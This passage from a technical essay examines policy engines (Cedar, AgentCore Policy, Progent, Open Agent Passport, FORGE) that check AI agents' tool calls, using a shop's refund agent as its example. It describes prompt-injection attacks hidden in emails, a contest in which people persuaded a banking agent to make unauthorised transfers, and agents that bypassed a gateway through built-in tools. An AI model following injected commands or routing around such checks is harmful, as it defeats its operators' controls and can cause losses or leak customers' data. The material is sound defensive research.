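) when {
    context.amount > 0 && context.amount < 50000 &&
    context.refunded_today + context.amount <= 50000 &&
    context.looked_up.contains(resource)
};
```

Here `refunded_today` is the total the customer has already received today, and `looked_up` is the set of orders the agent has looked up. The shop would add both to the schema. In the afternoon, the sum is 30,000 + 30,000, which is more than 50,000, so Cedar refuses. It also refuses if the order isn't in `looked_up`, which enforces Rule 3.

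Besides keeping both values up to date, the gateway has to process each customer's refunds one at a time. If two requests for $300 arrive together and the gateway reads the total before either refund goes through, both requests will contain a total of zero and Cedar will allow both.

The solver has no information about where these values come from. If the shop asks whether the daily limit already rules out any refund above $500, making the `< 50000` condition unnecessary, the solver might return a counterexample with a $600 refund to a customer whose total for the day is minus $100. The schema allows this because it specifies a value's type but not its range. Completeness guarantees that a counterexample fits the schema, but the shop still has to judge whether it could happen.

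Adding two numbers can also cause an error, because evaluation fails if the sum is too large for 64 bits. Cedar then ignores the rule. This is harmless in the example above, where ignoring the `permit` rule means refusing the refund. But suppose the shop permitted refunds of any size and used a `forbid` rule to stop those that take the total above $500. A large enough amount would make the addition fail, Cedar would ignore the `forbid` rule, and the refund would go through. The validator accepts such a rule because both values are numbers, but the tool's `never-errors` command would find the problem.

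### The case for a more expressive language

Cedar's restrictions seem to rule out little that ordinary access control needs. Cutler and colleagues reproduced two of OpenFGA's example applications in Cedar, with one simplification, and translated a sample of AWS policies by hand without much difficulty.

Security comparisons also tend to favour the smaller language. In 2024, AWS paid the security company Trail of Bits to compare Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA. According to *Comparative Assessment via Threat Model*, a post on a threat-modelling forum, Trail of Bits described a generic system using such a language, listed the threats to it, and judged how well each language mitigates them. Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* turns that work into 27 test cases. Cedar passes 17 and fails 4, including one about arithmetic overflow and missing entities. The other 6 don't apply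 to it. Rego passes 7 and fails 18.

These scores are weak evidence. Nine of Cedar's results and seven of Rego's are predictions rather than measurements. Rego fails a speed test with 1,000 sets but passes it with 10,000 and 100,000, which suggests that the timing is unreliable. A language can also benefit from leaving features out, since one without network functions can't fail a test of them. Teleport, which paid for the project and has its own engine in the table, advises against using the results to compare engines. It doesn't treat Cedar as the winner, and describes it as less flexible for complex rules outside typical access control.

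Some objections to Cedar are out of date. Styra, the company whose engineers created OPA, complains in *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar* that Cedar's only official library is for Rust. Cedar now lists a Go version and Java bindings among its projects.

Cedar's restrictions still limit what its policies can express. OPA could score a Terraform plan because Rego can add up the weights of any number of changes. Cedar can't add up a list of unknown length, so an application would have to work out the score itself and send Cedar the total. That moves part of the authorization logic out of the policy, which is similar to the complaint Cutler and colleagues make about Rego when an application works out group memberships beforehand. If an agent's plan contained several refunds to one customer, the shop would have to add them up in the gateway's own code, which Cedar's solver does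 not analyse.

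## Treating an agent's tool call as an access request

AWS uses Cedar in Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which decides whether an agent may make a tool call. Bedrock is AWS's service for language models, and AgentCore is the part that runs agents. AWS introduced Policy in preview on December 2, 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made it generally available in thirteen AWS regions on March 3, 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

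The product treats a tool call as an access request in which the user is the principal, the tool is the action, and the tool's arguments are the context. An AgentCore gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools, sends each call to a policy engine, and forwards the call only if the engine allows it. An engine with no policies denies every call.

### Why AWS puts the check outside the model

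AWS argues that a language model is an untrusted component. Nobody can predict its output with certainty, and it does not reliably distinguish instructions from data, so an attacker can plant commands in a document or a tool's result (*prompt injection*). The program that runs the tools can still refuse a call, even when the model has been misled. Safety training and written instructions cannot guarantee this protection, because an injected command may override them. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable, but they scatter the rules across tools, which is the problem policy as code solves.

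In *aiAuthZ*, which presents a similar gateway, Kodathala (2026) ran 15 models through eight scenarios in which somebody tries to get an agent to make a dangerous call. A scenario counted as a refusal only if the model refused in all five runs. The fully tested models refused in 38% to 100% of scenarios. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused in all eight, while Opus 4.8, from the same company and the most expensive model in the test, refused in four. Eight scenarios are too few to rank models, but an organization that relied on refusals could become less safe just by switching models. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call got through, which Kodathala acknowledges was bound to happen because the policy denied those tools to that caller.

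AWS also considers two alternatives. The first is a fixed workflow, in which a developer programs the steps in advance and the model only fills in the gaps. AWS objects that this defeats the purpose of using an agent, and that the model's output can still do harm at any step. The second is to have a person approve the agent's actions. AWS expects human approval always to have a role in critical operations, but relying on it as the main control makes the agent less autonomous, and people who have to approve too many actions stop paying attention.

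AWS has a product to sell, and its objection to fixed workflows seems weak for a business like the shop. Most refunds follow the same three steps, and a program that always looks up the order first would enforce Rule 3 without any policy. The burden of approving actions depends on how often the agent needs approval. Researchers have measured this frequency for Progent, a system described below.

### A schema generated from the tools

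In the previous section, somebody had to write a Cedar schema for the shop. AgentCore generates one from the descriptions that tools publish under the Model Context Protocol. AWS's *Schema constraints* sets out the mapping:

| Part of the request | In AgentCore |
|---|---|
| Principal | A user who logged in with a signed token, or an AWS identity |
| Action | One tool |
| Resource | The gateway |
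| Context | The tool's arguments, with their types |

The shop could write Rule 1 as follows, for customers whose login says that their account is active:

```
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund",
    resource is AgentCore::Gateway
) when {
    principal.hasTag("account") &&
    principal.getTag("account") == "active" &&
    context.input.amount > 0 && context.input.amount < 500
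};
```

The tags hold facts from the login token, and `context.input` holds the arguments. (This assumes that the tool takes whole dollars. If its description allows fractions, AgentCore uses Cedar's decimal type, which needs a different comparison.)

The resource in this request is the gateway, whereas for a storage bucket it is the file that somebody wants to read. Order 1182 appears only as text in the arguments. Policy authors can't define an `Order` entity, so a policy can't use the order's owner or price. They also can't add the context fields `refunded_today` and `looked_up`, which Cedar used to enforce Rules 2 and 3 in the previous section. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, ordinary Cedar conditions can use the current time as well as the arguments.

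AWS has since added Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can express rules about earlier calls. However, InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not support these rules.

### Drafting a policy with a language model

An administrator can describe in ordinary English which tools an agent may call and when. A language model translates the description into Cedar policies, which AgentCore then checks. First, Cedar's validator compares the policies with the schema. Then Cedar's analysis looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. Any errors are used to revise the next draft.

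AWS gives an example of each kind of mistake. One policy allows bulk discounts if the quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the customer has Platinum status, which covers every order. Another was meant to allow refunds to customers with Gold or Platinum status, but it requires both, so no customer qualifies.

Like Access Analyzer's ready-made questions, these checks are convenient because they don't need a separate specification. But they can't catch a plausible policy that differs from what the administrator wanted. For example, AWS's sample policy from the first section allows refunds below $500, although the requirement was "$500 or less". It would pass both stages because it uses real arguments and allows some refunds but denies others.

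When the administrator attaches policies to a gateway, AgentCore analyses them together. In another of AWS's examples, one policy permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and a second forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The `forbid` rule overrides the `permit` rule, so the `permit` rule never has any effect. Somebody may have typed `<` instead of `>`. If the analysis finds an error like this, AgentCore does not attach the policies and describes the problem.

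The policies also affect which tools the gateway shows the model. An agent normally begins by requesting a list of the available tools. The gateway uses partial evaluation, with the arguments left unknown, to find the tools that the policies would refuse in every case, and leaves those off the list. If the shop never lets its agent delete orders, the model won't see a tool for deleting them. A model could still guess a hidden tool's name or read it in a document, so AWS slightly overstates the protection when it says that an agent can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. The gateway would refuse that call anyway, so hiding tools is useful but not necessary for enforcing the policies.

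### An exception that allows more

Administrators also have to review changes to policies that already work. In AWS's example, a policy allows a bulk discount on an order of at least 50 items unless the order includes limited-edition products. A developer adds a condition to the `unless` clause, which now blocks the discount only if the order includes limited-edition products and has more than 200 items.

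The new version is longer and looks stricter. Let *L* mean that the order includes a limited-edition product, and let *q* be the number of items:

old: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L

new: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

To find out whether the change allows anything new, a solver looks for an order that satisfies the new formula but not the old one. The two together simplify to

L ∧ 50 ≤ q ≤ 200

The new version of the discount policy allows an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old version denies. The same is true of any other quantity from 50 to 200. The old version allows no order that the new one denies, because both give the same answer for orders without limited-edition products. The analysis therefore labels the discount tool "more permissive". It labels the refund tool, whose policy did not change, "equivalent".

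The label doesn't show whether the change is a mistake, since the shop may want to sell more limited-edition goods. It also doesn't include 73 or the range from 50 to 200, so the developer still has to work out what the new version allows.

The solver does all this before the agent proposes anything. When the agent later requests a discount on 73 items, the engine only evaluates the policy, without running a solver.

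### Progent: comparing policies while the agent works

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) brings the solver closer to the agent's calls by giving each task its own policy, a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. As in Cedar, rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The rules contain no principal because each policy covers a single task for a single user.

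A language model writes the first version of the policy from the user's request. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. One task on the list is to send a summary of recent emails over Slack, so the policy has to expand to let the agent read emails and send Slack messages. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the policy can narrow to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected command to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

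But the language model that updates the policy reads the same emails, and the injected command might persuade it to add such a rule. Before applying an update, Progent therefore uses Z3 to check, for each tool, whether

new policy ⇒ old policy

is valid. If it is, the update only removes permissions and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update would allow at least one new call, and it needs approval. This is Zelkova's comparison again, except that a language model is editing the policy in the middle of a task. Only 6% of the updates in the experiments needed approval. That makes approval fatigue less of a worry, although those few decisions are the ones where an attacker may be involved.

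Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks, such as banking and email, with attackers' commands hidden in the data. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

These figures provide little evidence about the solver, because in both tests Progent automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the solver's comparisons didn't block anything. The improvement came from the language model's policies and from evaluating each call against them. Even without updates, the initial policies cut the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. Automatically rejecting every expansion gave slightly better security than approving them all, and when a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

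Such a system also has less to fix in newer models. Kodathala tested two 2026 models, each on 20 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking section, and none of the attacks succeeded even without a defence.

### The Open Agent Passport

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) treats the agent itself as the principal. It presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification that gives each agent a signed list of its capabilities and limits, such as a maximum of $5,000 per payment. Before every tool call, the software that runs the agent pauses and sends the call to a checker for a decision. The checker verifies the passport's signature, confirms that the agent has the necessary capability and compares the call's arguments with the limits. If the checker is unavailable, the agent can't make the call.

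The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the server, excluding network time. Applying the rules took about 15 milliseconds, and the rest went to finding the passport, signing a record of the decision and handling the web request. With an engine as fast as Cedar's, those other steps would take up almost all of the time.

Uchibeke also reports a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers:

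| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Under the permissive policy, 202 attempts failed because the model did not request a transfer. The other 586 reached the policy engine, which blocked only five. Nobody beat the restrictive policy, despite a $5,000 prize.

However, the restrictive policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it could not have made a legitimate transfer either. Removing its transfer tool would have worked equally well. A better test would let ordinary customers send money and count how many of their transfers and the attackers' transfers went through. The contestants also chose which level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software. The contest does illustrate that a persuaded model couldn't override the engine, and that an engine with a loose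 policy stops almost nothing.

The first version of the passport checks each call separately, so it can't reliably enforce a rule that depends on a running total, such as the shop's Rule 2.

### Whose authority applies

An access request can include only one principal, but a support agent's call involves both a customer and the agent acting on the customer's behalf. Suppose the shop gives the agent its own identity and lets it look up every order, since it serves every customer. If Dana asks about Lee's order, the engine will allow the lookup because the agent has permission, even though Dana doesn't.

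Making Dana the principal is a better start, but AgentCore's policies still can't determine who placed order 1182, so another system has to. AWS describes an agent that fetches records from Salesforce, a customer database. AgentCore issues a token that identifies both the user and the agent, then exchanges the user's credentials for a token that gives access to Salesforce on that user's behalf. Salesforce returns only the records that user may see. If the shop's order system worked the same way, it would refuse to show Lee's order to Dana, but a proof about the Cedar policy would not cover that refusal.

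A single login may not be enough if several people can write to the same agent. In Kodathala's system, users sign every message, and a tool call carries the authority of whoever sent the latest verified message. Someone who writes "the owner has approved this" gains no extra authority, because the signature still identifies the sender.

Kodathala recreated nine incidents from a two-week study of live agents and compared this design with one that checked only the tool and its arguments. The full design blocked all nine, and the simpler one blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner legitimately needed, so a policy that ignored identity had to allow both people or block both. Kodathala wrote the simpler version in the style of the Open Agent Passport, so the result measures the value of identity checks, not the quality of Uchibeke's software.

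Identity checks don't help when Dana's own agent reads a malicious email while working for Dana. Any call it then makes carries Dana's authority, and only rules about the call's arguments can stop it. In the AgentDojo banking tests, Kodathala's gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that the models made for the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

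### Fields from a token and fields from the model

The login token is signed, so a model can't promote a customer to Platinum status by writing "Platinum" in a tool call. The call's arguments don't have this protection, so AWS uses a policy to limit them to acceptable values, whatever the model writes.

Whether that is enough depends on what the tool does with the argument. The shop's refund tool pays out exactly the `amount` in the call. Even if the model invents that number, the policy checks the same number the tool pays, so the limit holds.

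Another of AWS's sample policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the `orderDate`, which is also an argument. The date is a fact about the past, and the model may get it wrong, perhaps because the customer misremembered it. The policy will then correctly apply the 90-day rule to the wrong date. To prevent this, the refund tool has to compare the date with the shop's records, or the tool that makes the payment has to look up the date itself.

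Cedar's analysis can't distinguish these cases, so the shop has to check, for each argument, whether the tool will act on it or whether the policy is relying on an unverified value supplied by the model.

### Text and commands

A policy can compare an argument with a fixed value or a pattern, but this comparison may not show what the argument will do. For example, many coding agents have a tool that runs a command on a computer. The command is a single piece of text, and its effect depends on the programs and files on that computer. A pattern can match one wording of a command, but the same command can usually be written in many ways.

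Uchibeke cites NVIDIA guidance that checks in the application are insufficient here, because the application can't track what happens after it starts another program. NVIDIA recommends running such agents inside isolated virtual machines. Isolation and policy checks catch different problems. In Uchibeke's example, an agent with a $100 limit tries to make a $500 payment. An isolated machine that allows connections to the payment service will let the payment through, but a policy check will refuse it.

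The text of an email is just as opaque. For such cases, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how a separate service, Guardrails, can score content for safety or for signs of an attack. A policy can then compare the score with a threshold. The comparison is exact, but the decision can still be wrong if the score is wrong. Kodathala gave the eight attack prompts to a content-safety classifier, which flagged four. The other four read like ordinary requests, but the sender had no right to make them.

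The shop could also avoid the question by replacing `send_email` with a narrower tool that takes an order number and sends a standard refund notice to the address on that order. Applying the policy would then not require interpreting any text written by the model. But the model could no longer answer unusual questions by email, which is part of why the shop wanted an agent.

### Calls that never reach the gateway

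Security engineers call the requirement to check every access *complete mediation*. Cloud storage meets it easily because the storage service checks each request itself before returning a file. An agent's gateway is a separate component, and AgentCore's policies apply only to calls that pass through it.

Kodathala tested two agent programs that had built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web. When these tools were left on alongside the gateway, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Progent also can't check built-in tools if a user runs it as a separate program in front of the agent's other tools. It can check them only if the developer adds it to the agent's code.

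Kodathala suggests three remedies, from weakest to strongest. The company can scan the agent's configuration for built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. It can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Or it can keep passwords and access keys on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after approving it. If the shop keeps the key to its payment system there, a refund request that bypasses the gateway will arrive without the key and fail.

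Some companies check calls in more than one place and expect the same policy to give the same answers everywhere. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested this in November 2026 on Oathpost, a system Shaw built. Oathpost can intercept a call inside the agent's program, in front of a tool server, on the network, or just before a coding agent runs a tool. All four points use the same policy engine. Shaw ran 1,540 test cases and compared the other three points with the one inside the agent's program. The decision, reasons and record matched in every comparison where a point could represent the case and obtained a decision, which came to 1,865 comparisons per run.

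Shaw found one defect with automatically generated tests, after the hand-written tests had missed it. In five cases, one of the interception points never called the policy engine, although the policy and the engine were both correct. The median decision took between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds on a laptop, depending on the interception point. Shaw tested only one system, so the results don't show how common such defects are elsewhere.

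The study also found that two of the interception points could not represent about 77% of the cases, and a third could not represent 24%. For example, a rule about where a call may connect has no effect at a point that doesn't receive the call's destination. Shaw attributes most of the larger gaps to how the tests drove the software, but still advises operators to confirm that each rule can take effect wherever they rely on it.

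Shaw also advises operators to have the system refuse a call if no decision arrives. Default deny doesn't guarantee this, because an engine can't deny a request it never receives.

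## When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A customer writes to the shop three times in one day, and each time the agent refunds $200. Each refund is below $500, so Rule 1 allows all three. Together they come to $600, which breaks Rule 2. Rule 4 can be broken in a similar way. The agent has to look up orders and send emails, so the shop allows both. But if the agent looks up Lee's order and then emails Lee's address to a stranger, the two permitted calls together break Rule 4.

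A policy engine that receives only the current call can't detect either problem. Operating system designers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, because users could create files and pass access rights to one another. Each act of sharing might be harmless, but a series of them could open a file to someone its owner didn't know.

### Can a right ever reach the wrong person?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represent the permissions in a computer system as a table called an *access matrix*. It has a row for each subject (typically a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. In their example, Sam has created two files and shared them with Joe:

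| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Subjects change the matrix through *commands*. A command checks that certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed list of operations, which can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects. The command Sam used to share Data checks that Sam owns the file, then enters "read" in Joe's cell for that file.

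The *safety question* is whether any sequence of permitted commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues usually remove the owner and anyone the owner trusts from the matrix before asking it. Otherwise the answer would nearly always be yes, since Sam, as the owner, can give the file to anybody.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Alice owns a file, and nobody starts with the right to read anything. Only one command can grant "read", and whoever uses it must already have that right to the file, so no sequence of commands can give it to anyone.

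That argument depended on the particular commands. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof uses an access matrix to imitate a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols along a tape:

- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself. So does the machine's current state, at the cell the machine is reading.
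- Each step of the machine becomes a command, which checks for the current state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones.
- If the machine moves past the end of the tape it has used so far, the command creates another subject.

The machine's final state is also a right, which appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches it. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can answer the safety question for every access matrix.

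Harrison and colleagues did find an algorithm for *mono-operational* systems, in which each command performs a single operation. Their proof wrongly assumed that deletions never matter, but Tripunitara and Li repaired it. The restriction is severe because a command can't both create a file and make somebody its owner, and Harrison and colleagues call such systems "not terribly realistic". The question is also decidable if the commands can't create anything, but it is then PSPACE-complete, as are the policy comparisons that Zelkova usually finishes in a fraction of a second.

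It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe, as the example with Alice's file shows. The shop's agent can't create accounts or pass on rights, so it is far from the hard case. An agent that can start other agents and give them access to tools is closer to it.

### Policies in a changing environment

Refunds change facts, such as how much a customer has received today, but not anyone's permissions. Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies*, analyse a policy together with such changing facts. Two of them had worked on Margrave, and their example again comes from software for managing academic conferences.

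One of their policies lets reviewers read a paper's scores after submitting their own review. If a reviewer submits a review and the chair then discovers a conflict of interest, the reviewer can still read the scores. This is hard to notice from the policy alone because the problem arises only when the events happen in that order. A second version of the policy checks for a conflict when the reviewer asks to see the scores.

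Dougherty and colleagues find such problems automatically by describing the environment as a state machine, in which each state is a set of facts and events lead from one state to another. They remove every transition that the policy denies, then search the states that can still be reached for one in which something forbidden is true.

For the shop, a state could be the total that one customer has received today. If every refund is $200, the states are

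0 → 200 → 400 → 600

Rule 1 permits all three refunds, so the search reaches 600 and returns that sequence of refunds as a counterexample. The Cedar policy with `refunded_today` blocks the third refund because 400 + 200 is more than 500, so no state above 500 is reachable.

Dougherty and colleagues show that, for a finite model and a fixed goal, the search takes time polynomial in the number of states and the number of things in each state. But the number of states can make the search impractical. With amounts in cents, one customer has 50,001 possible totals from zero to $500, and two customers have about 2.5 billion combinations. Somebody also has to write the model, and if it leaves out the refunds that staff make through the accounting system, the result won't cover them.

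A model of the environment also improves comparisons between policies. Suppose a policy author replaces "has reviewed the paper" with "was assigned the paper" in the rule about scores. If the software accepts reviews only from assigned reviewers, the new rule allows everything the old one did, but you can't tell this from the two rules alone. The Cedar solver lacked the same kind of information when it considered a customer whose refunds for the day totaled minus $100. A search through reachable states would never produce that customer if the model allowed only positive refunds.

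### Privilege escalation across cloud resources

In *privilege escalation*, a user or program gains powers that nobody meant it to have. Cloud permissions can allow this through a series of permitted steps. In AWS, a role may have permission to act as another role or to change what other roles can do. Each permission can be reasonable by itself, but if they form a loop, a role with few permissions may be able to make itself an administrator.

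*Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes Security Invariants, a tool AWS uses to find such loops before launching a service. The tool takes a snapshot of the service's resources and builds a graph with a node for each. Zelkova determines from the policies whether one resource can access another, and the tool adds an edge wherever it can. A second program then searches the graph for patterns that AWS's security rules forbid. Zelkova's SMT solver therefore evaluates only single requests, and the graph search combines the results.

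Security Invariants can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. The engineers responsible for the services marked 7.0% of its findings as not useful: 5.2% because another control already dealt with the risk, 1.7% because the resources were only for testing, and 0.1% because the tool was wrong. These figures don't measure how many risks it missed. The tool also avoids the general safety question by looking for specified patterns in current permissions, and AWS repeats the scan as permissions change.

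### FORGE: checking each action against its history

It is much easier to check whether an agent's proposed call would break a rule, given what has already happened, than to predict every sequence of calls the agent might make. FORGE, a tool that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, makes this check before each action. An earlier version of the work circulated as "Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems".

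FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results in an *event graph*. An edge from one event to a later one means that the first may have influenced the second. In the case of Lee's address, the graph might contain four events:

1. A stranger asks the agent about Lee's order.
2. The agent calls `look_up_order`.
3. The tool returns Lee's name and address.
4. The agent proposes a call to `send_email`, addressed to the stranger.

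Nobody can tell which parts of a conversation a language model used, so FORGE links everything in the model's history to its next output. It therefore treats event 4 as depending on events 1, 2 and 3. An unnecessary link may cause FORGE to block a harmless call, but a missing one may hide a leak.

A graph is more precise than a chronological log when several agents work at once. If one agent looks up Lee's order a second before another emails a supplier, the log lists the lookup first. The graph connects the two only if something passed from the first agent to the second.

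The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, the language that inspired Rego. The shop could write a simple version of Rule 4 like this:

```
customer_data(E) :- result_of(E, "look_up_order").
customer_data(E) :- depends_on(E, F), customer_data(F).

deny(A) :- email(A), outside_company(A), customer_data(A).
```

Here `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first rule labels event 3 as customer data. The second rule is recursive, so an event receives the label if it depends, directly or through a chain of other events, on one that has it. Event 4 depends on event 3, so it receives the label too. It is also an email to an outside address, so the last rule denies it.

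Palumbo and colleagues' example uses two such labels. One follows sensitive data, and the other, *taint*, follows untrusted input, such as a document from an outside company. The policy denies an email to an outsider only if the email has both labels. The agent can send an outsider a summary of the company's document or a sensitive report, but it can't send the report after an injected command may have influenced the agent. A support agent would gain less from this distinction because its customers' messages are untrusted, so almost every email it writes after a lookup would have both labels.

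FORGE can enforce Rule 2 as well, because its version of Datalog can add up a list. Palumbo and colleagues use this for a coding agent, which has to stop editing and run a security scan once it has changed more than 1,000 lines without one. That policy adds up past edits only, so the edit that crosses the limit goes through. If the shop copied it with a limit of $500, the total before the third $200 refund would be $400 and FORGE would allow the refund. The shop has to include the proposed amount:

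```
refunded(T) :- T = sum X : { past_refund(_, X) }.

deny(A) :- refund(A, X), refunded(T), T + X > 500.
```

For brevity, these rules assume a single customer and a single day. With Cedar, the gateway's own code had to keep the refund total, but in FORGE the total is part of the policy. FORGE builds its graph from one session at a time, so the shop would still have to supply any refunds from the customer's other conversations.

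### The verdict and its conditions

When an agent proposes an action, FORGE pauses it until the graph includes everything the action depends on. It then applies the rules to the facts in the graph, the action's arguments, and the user's verified identity. As in Cedar, a denial overrides an allow, but if the rules derive neither, FORGE uses a default chosen by the operator.

This procedure always ends because FORGE works with a finite list of facts about one history. The proof by Harrison and colleagues doesn't apply here, since it concerns all the sequences that could follow. For a fixed set of Datalog rules, the procedure's running time grows only polynomially with the number of facts. In tests with 32 agents at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured on the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured in the agents' own code.

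Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies will never run, provided two conditions hold. The first is complete mediation, which the previous section discussed for gateways. FORGE intercepts tool calls and the usual ways of making web requests, but an agent's code could still open a network connection by some other route. The second is *faithful observation*, meaning that the facts FORGE receives must be true and include everything relevant to the policy. For example, if a tool starts several tasks at once and FORGE doesn't record their messages separately, the graph may be incomplete when FORGE decides.

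A policy can also rely on a fact that is true but too general. In a policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for an airline's agent, the customer must confirm a booking before the agent makes it. The rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation and doesn't tie it to a particular reservation, so a customer who agreed to one booking could count as having agreed to the next.

Before deploying a policy, its author can check it for contradictions between allow and deny rules, check for redundant rules, and ask under what conditions it would block a sensitive action. Palumbo and colleagues warn that these analyses are not always complete for recursive policies. Dougherty and colleagues note that when Datalog programs can be recursive, no algorithm can decide, for every two programs, whether one always derives everything the other does. A stricter comparison called *uniform containment*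 is decidable. If it succeeds, the ordinary comparison would too, but it can fail for two policies that never differ in practice. Cedar avoids this problem because it has no recursive rules.

### What happened when agents ran under FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. They turned the benchmark's written policies for an airline and a retailer into Datalog. Three models attempted each of the 50 airline tasks four times with FORGE and four times without it. In both cases the agent also had the written policy in its instructions. The airline results were:

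| Model | Tasks completed without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% |

FORGE can block an agent's actions and still raise its success rate, because it tells the agent why it refused and the agent can then do something the policy allows. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model, and success in those rose by 31.1 percentage points. That accounts for the entire 6.8-point improvement across all 150. FORGE never intervened in the other 117, so any difference there was due to chance.

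The retail agents improved much less, from 86.3% to 87.4%. Palumbo and colleagues wrote both policies for rules that the benchmark uses to judge success, so this is a favourable test. A company whose rules are vaguer than an airline's baggage policy would probably gain less.

Attacks gave a different picture. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden commands that the previous section described, Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times for each defence. In the runs below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which already helps a model to stay on task:

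| Added defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, rules about each action | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, rules about the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The last row uses a strict policy from FIDES, an earlier system, which forbids the agent from doing anything consequential once it has read anything untrusted. The row above it uses Palumbo and colleagues' own policy, which checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. With their policy, the agent completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks, but the rate of successful attacks was slightly higher.

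Even so, the agent completed only 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7% without FORGE, so it lost about a quarter of the work it could otherwise do. Choosing the tools in advance stopped most of the attacks and lost only half as much work. FORGE's lower attack rate may justify the additional lost work for an agent that moves large sums of money, but probably not for one that answers questions about parcels. With newer models, FORGE would have fewer attacks to stop, but an overly strict policy would still block legitimate work.

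AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the attacker's call. If the calls FORGE blocked are counted as failed attacks, the attack success rate falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks appeared in the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test. The shop faces the same risk, because its agent could reveal Lee's address in a chat reply without sending any email.

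FORGE can check replies if the operator defines sending a reply as an action. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with personal assistants that share information on behalf of a person named Alex. Alex's manager asks whether Alex is free for a meeting. The first draft mentions doctor's appointments and stress over a failed client pitch. One of the policy's rules has a language model check the text for private reasons. The model finds them, so FORGE rejects the draft. The second draft gives only the free and busy times, and FORGE allows it. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could miss a detail, which would breach privacy.

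### Rules about order

A Datalog rule can enforce Rule 3 by requiring the event graph to contain an earlier lookup of the same order. Palumbo and colleagues use a similar rule for a coding agent, which may publish its code only after a security scanner has passed every edit. The graph must lead from each edit to a later scan, so scanning before editing doesn't satisfy the rule. In a demonstration, the agent wrote a search page that would have let visitors run their own database commands. FORGE blocked publication and sent the agent an instruction to run the scanner, which found the flaw. The agent then fixed the page and published it after it passed the scans.

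Temporal logic can express such rules more directly. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language of this kind for agents' tool calls. Two of the standard operators are G, "always", and F, "eventually". A shop that wants every refund to lead to an email could write

G(refund → F email)

which means that whenever a refund happens, an email happens at some point afterwards. In standard notation, Rule 3 becomes, for every order *o*,

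¬refund(*o*) W lookup(*o*)

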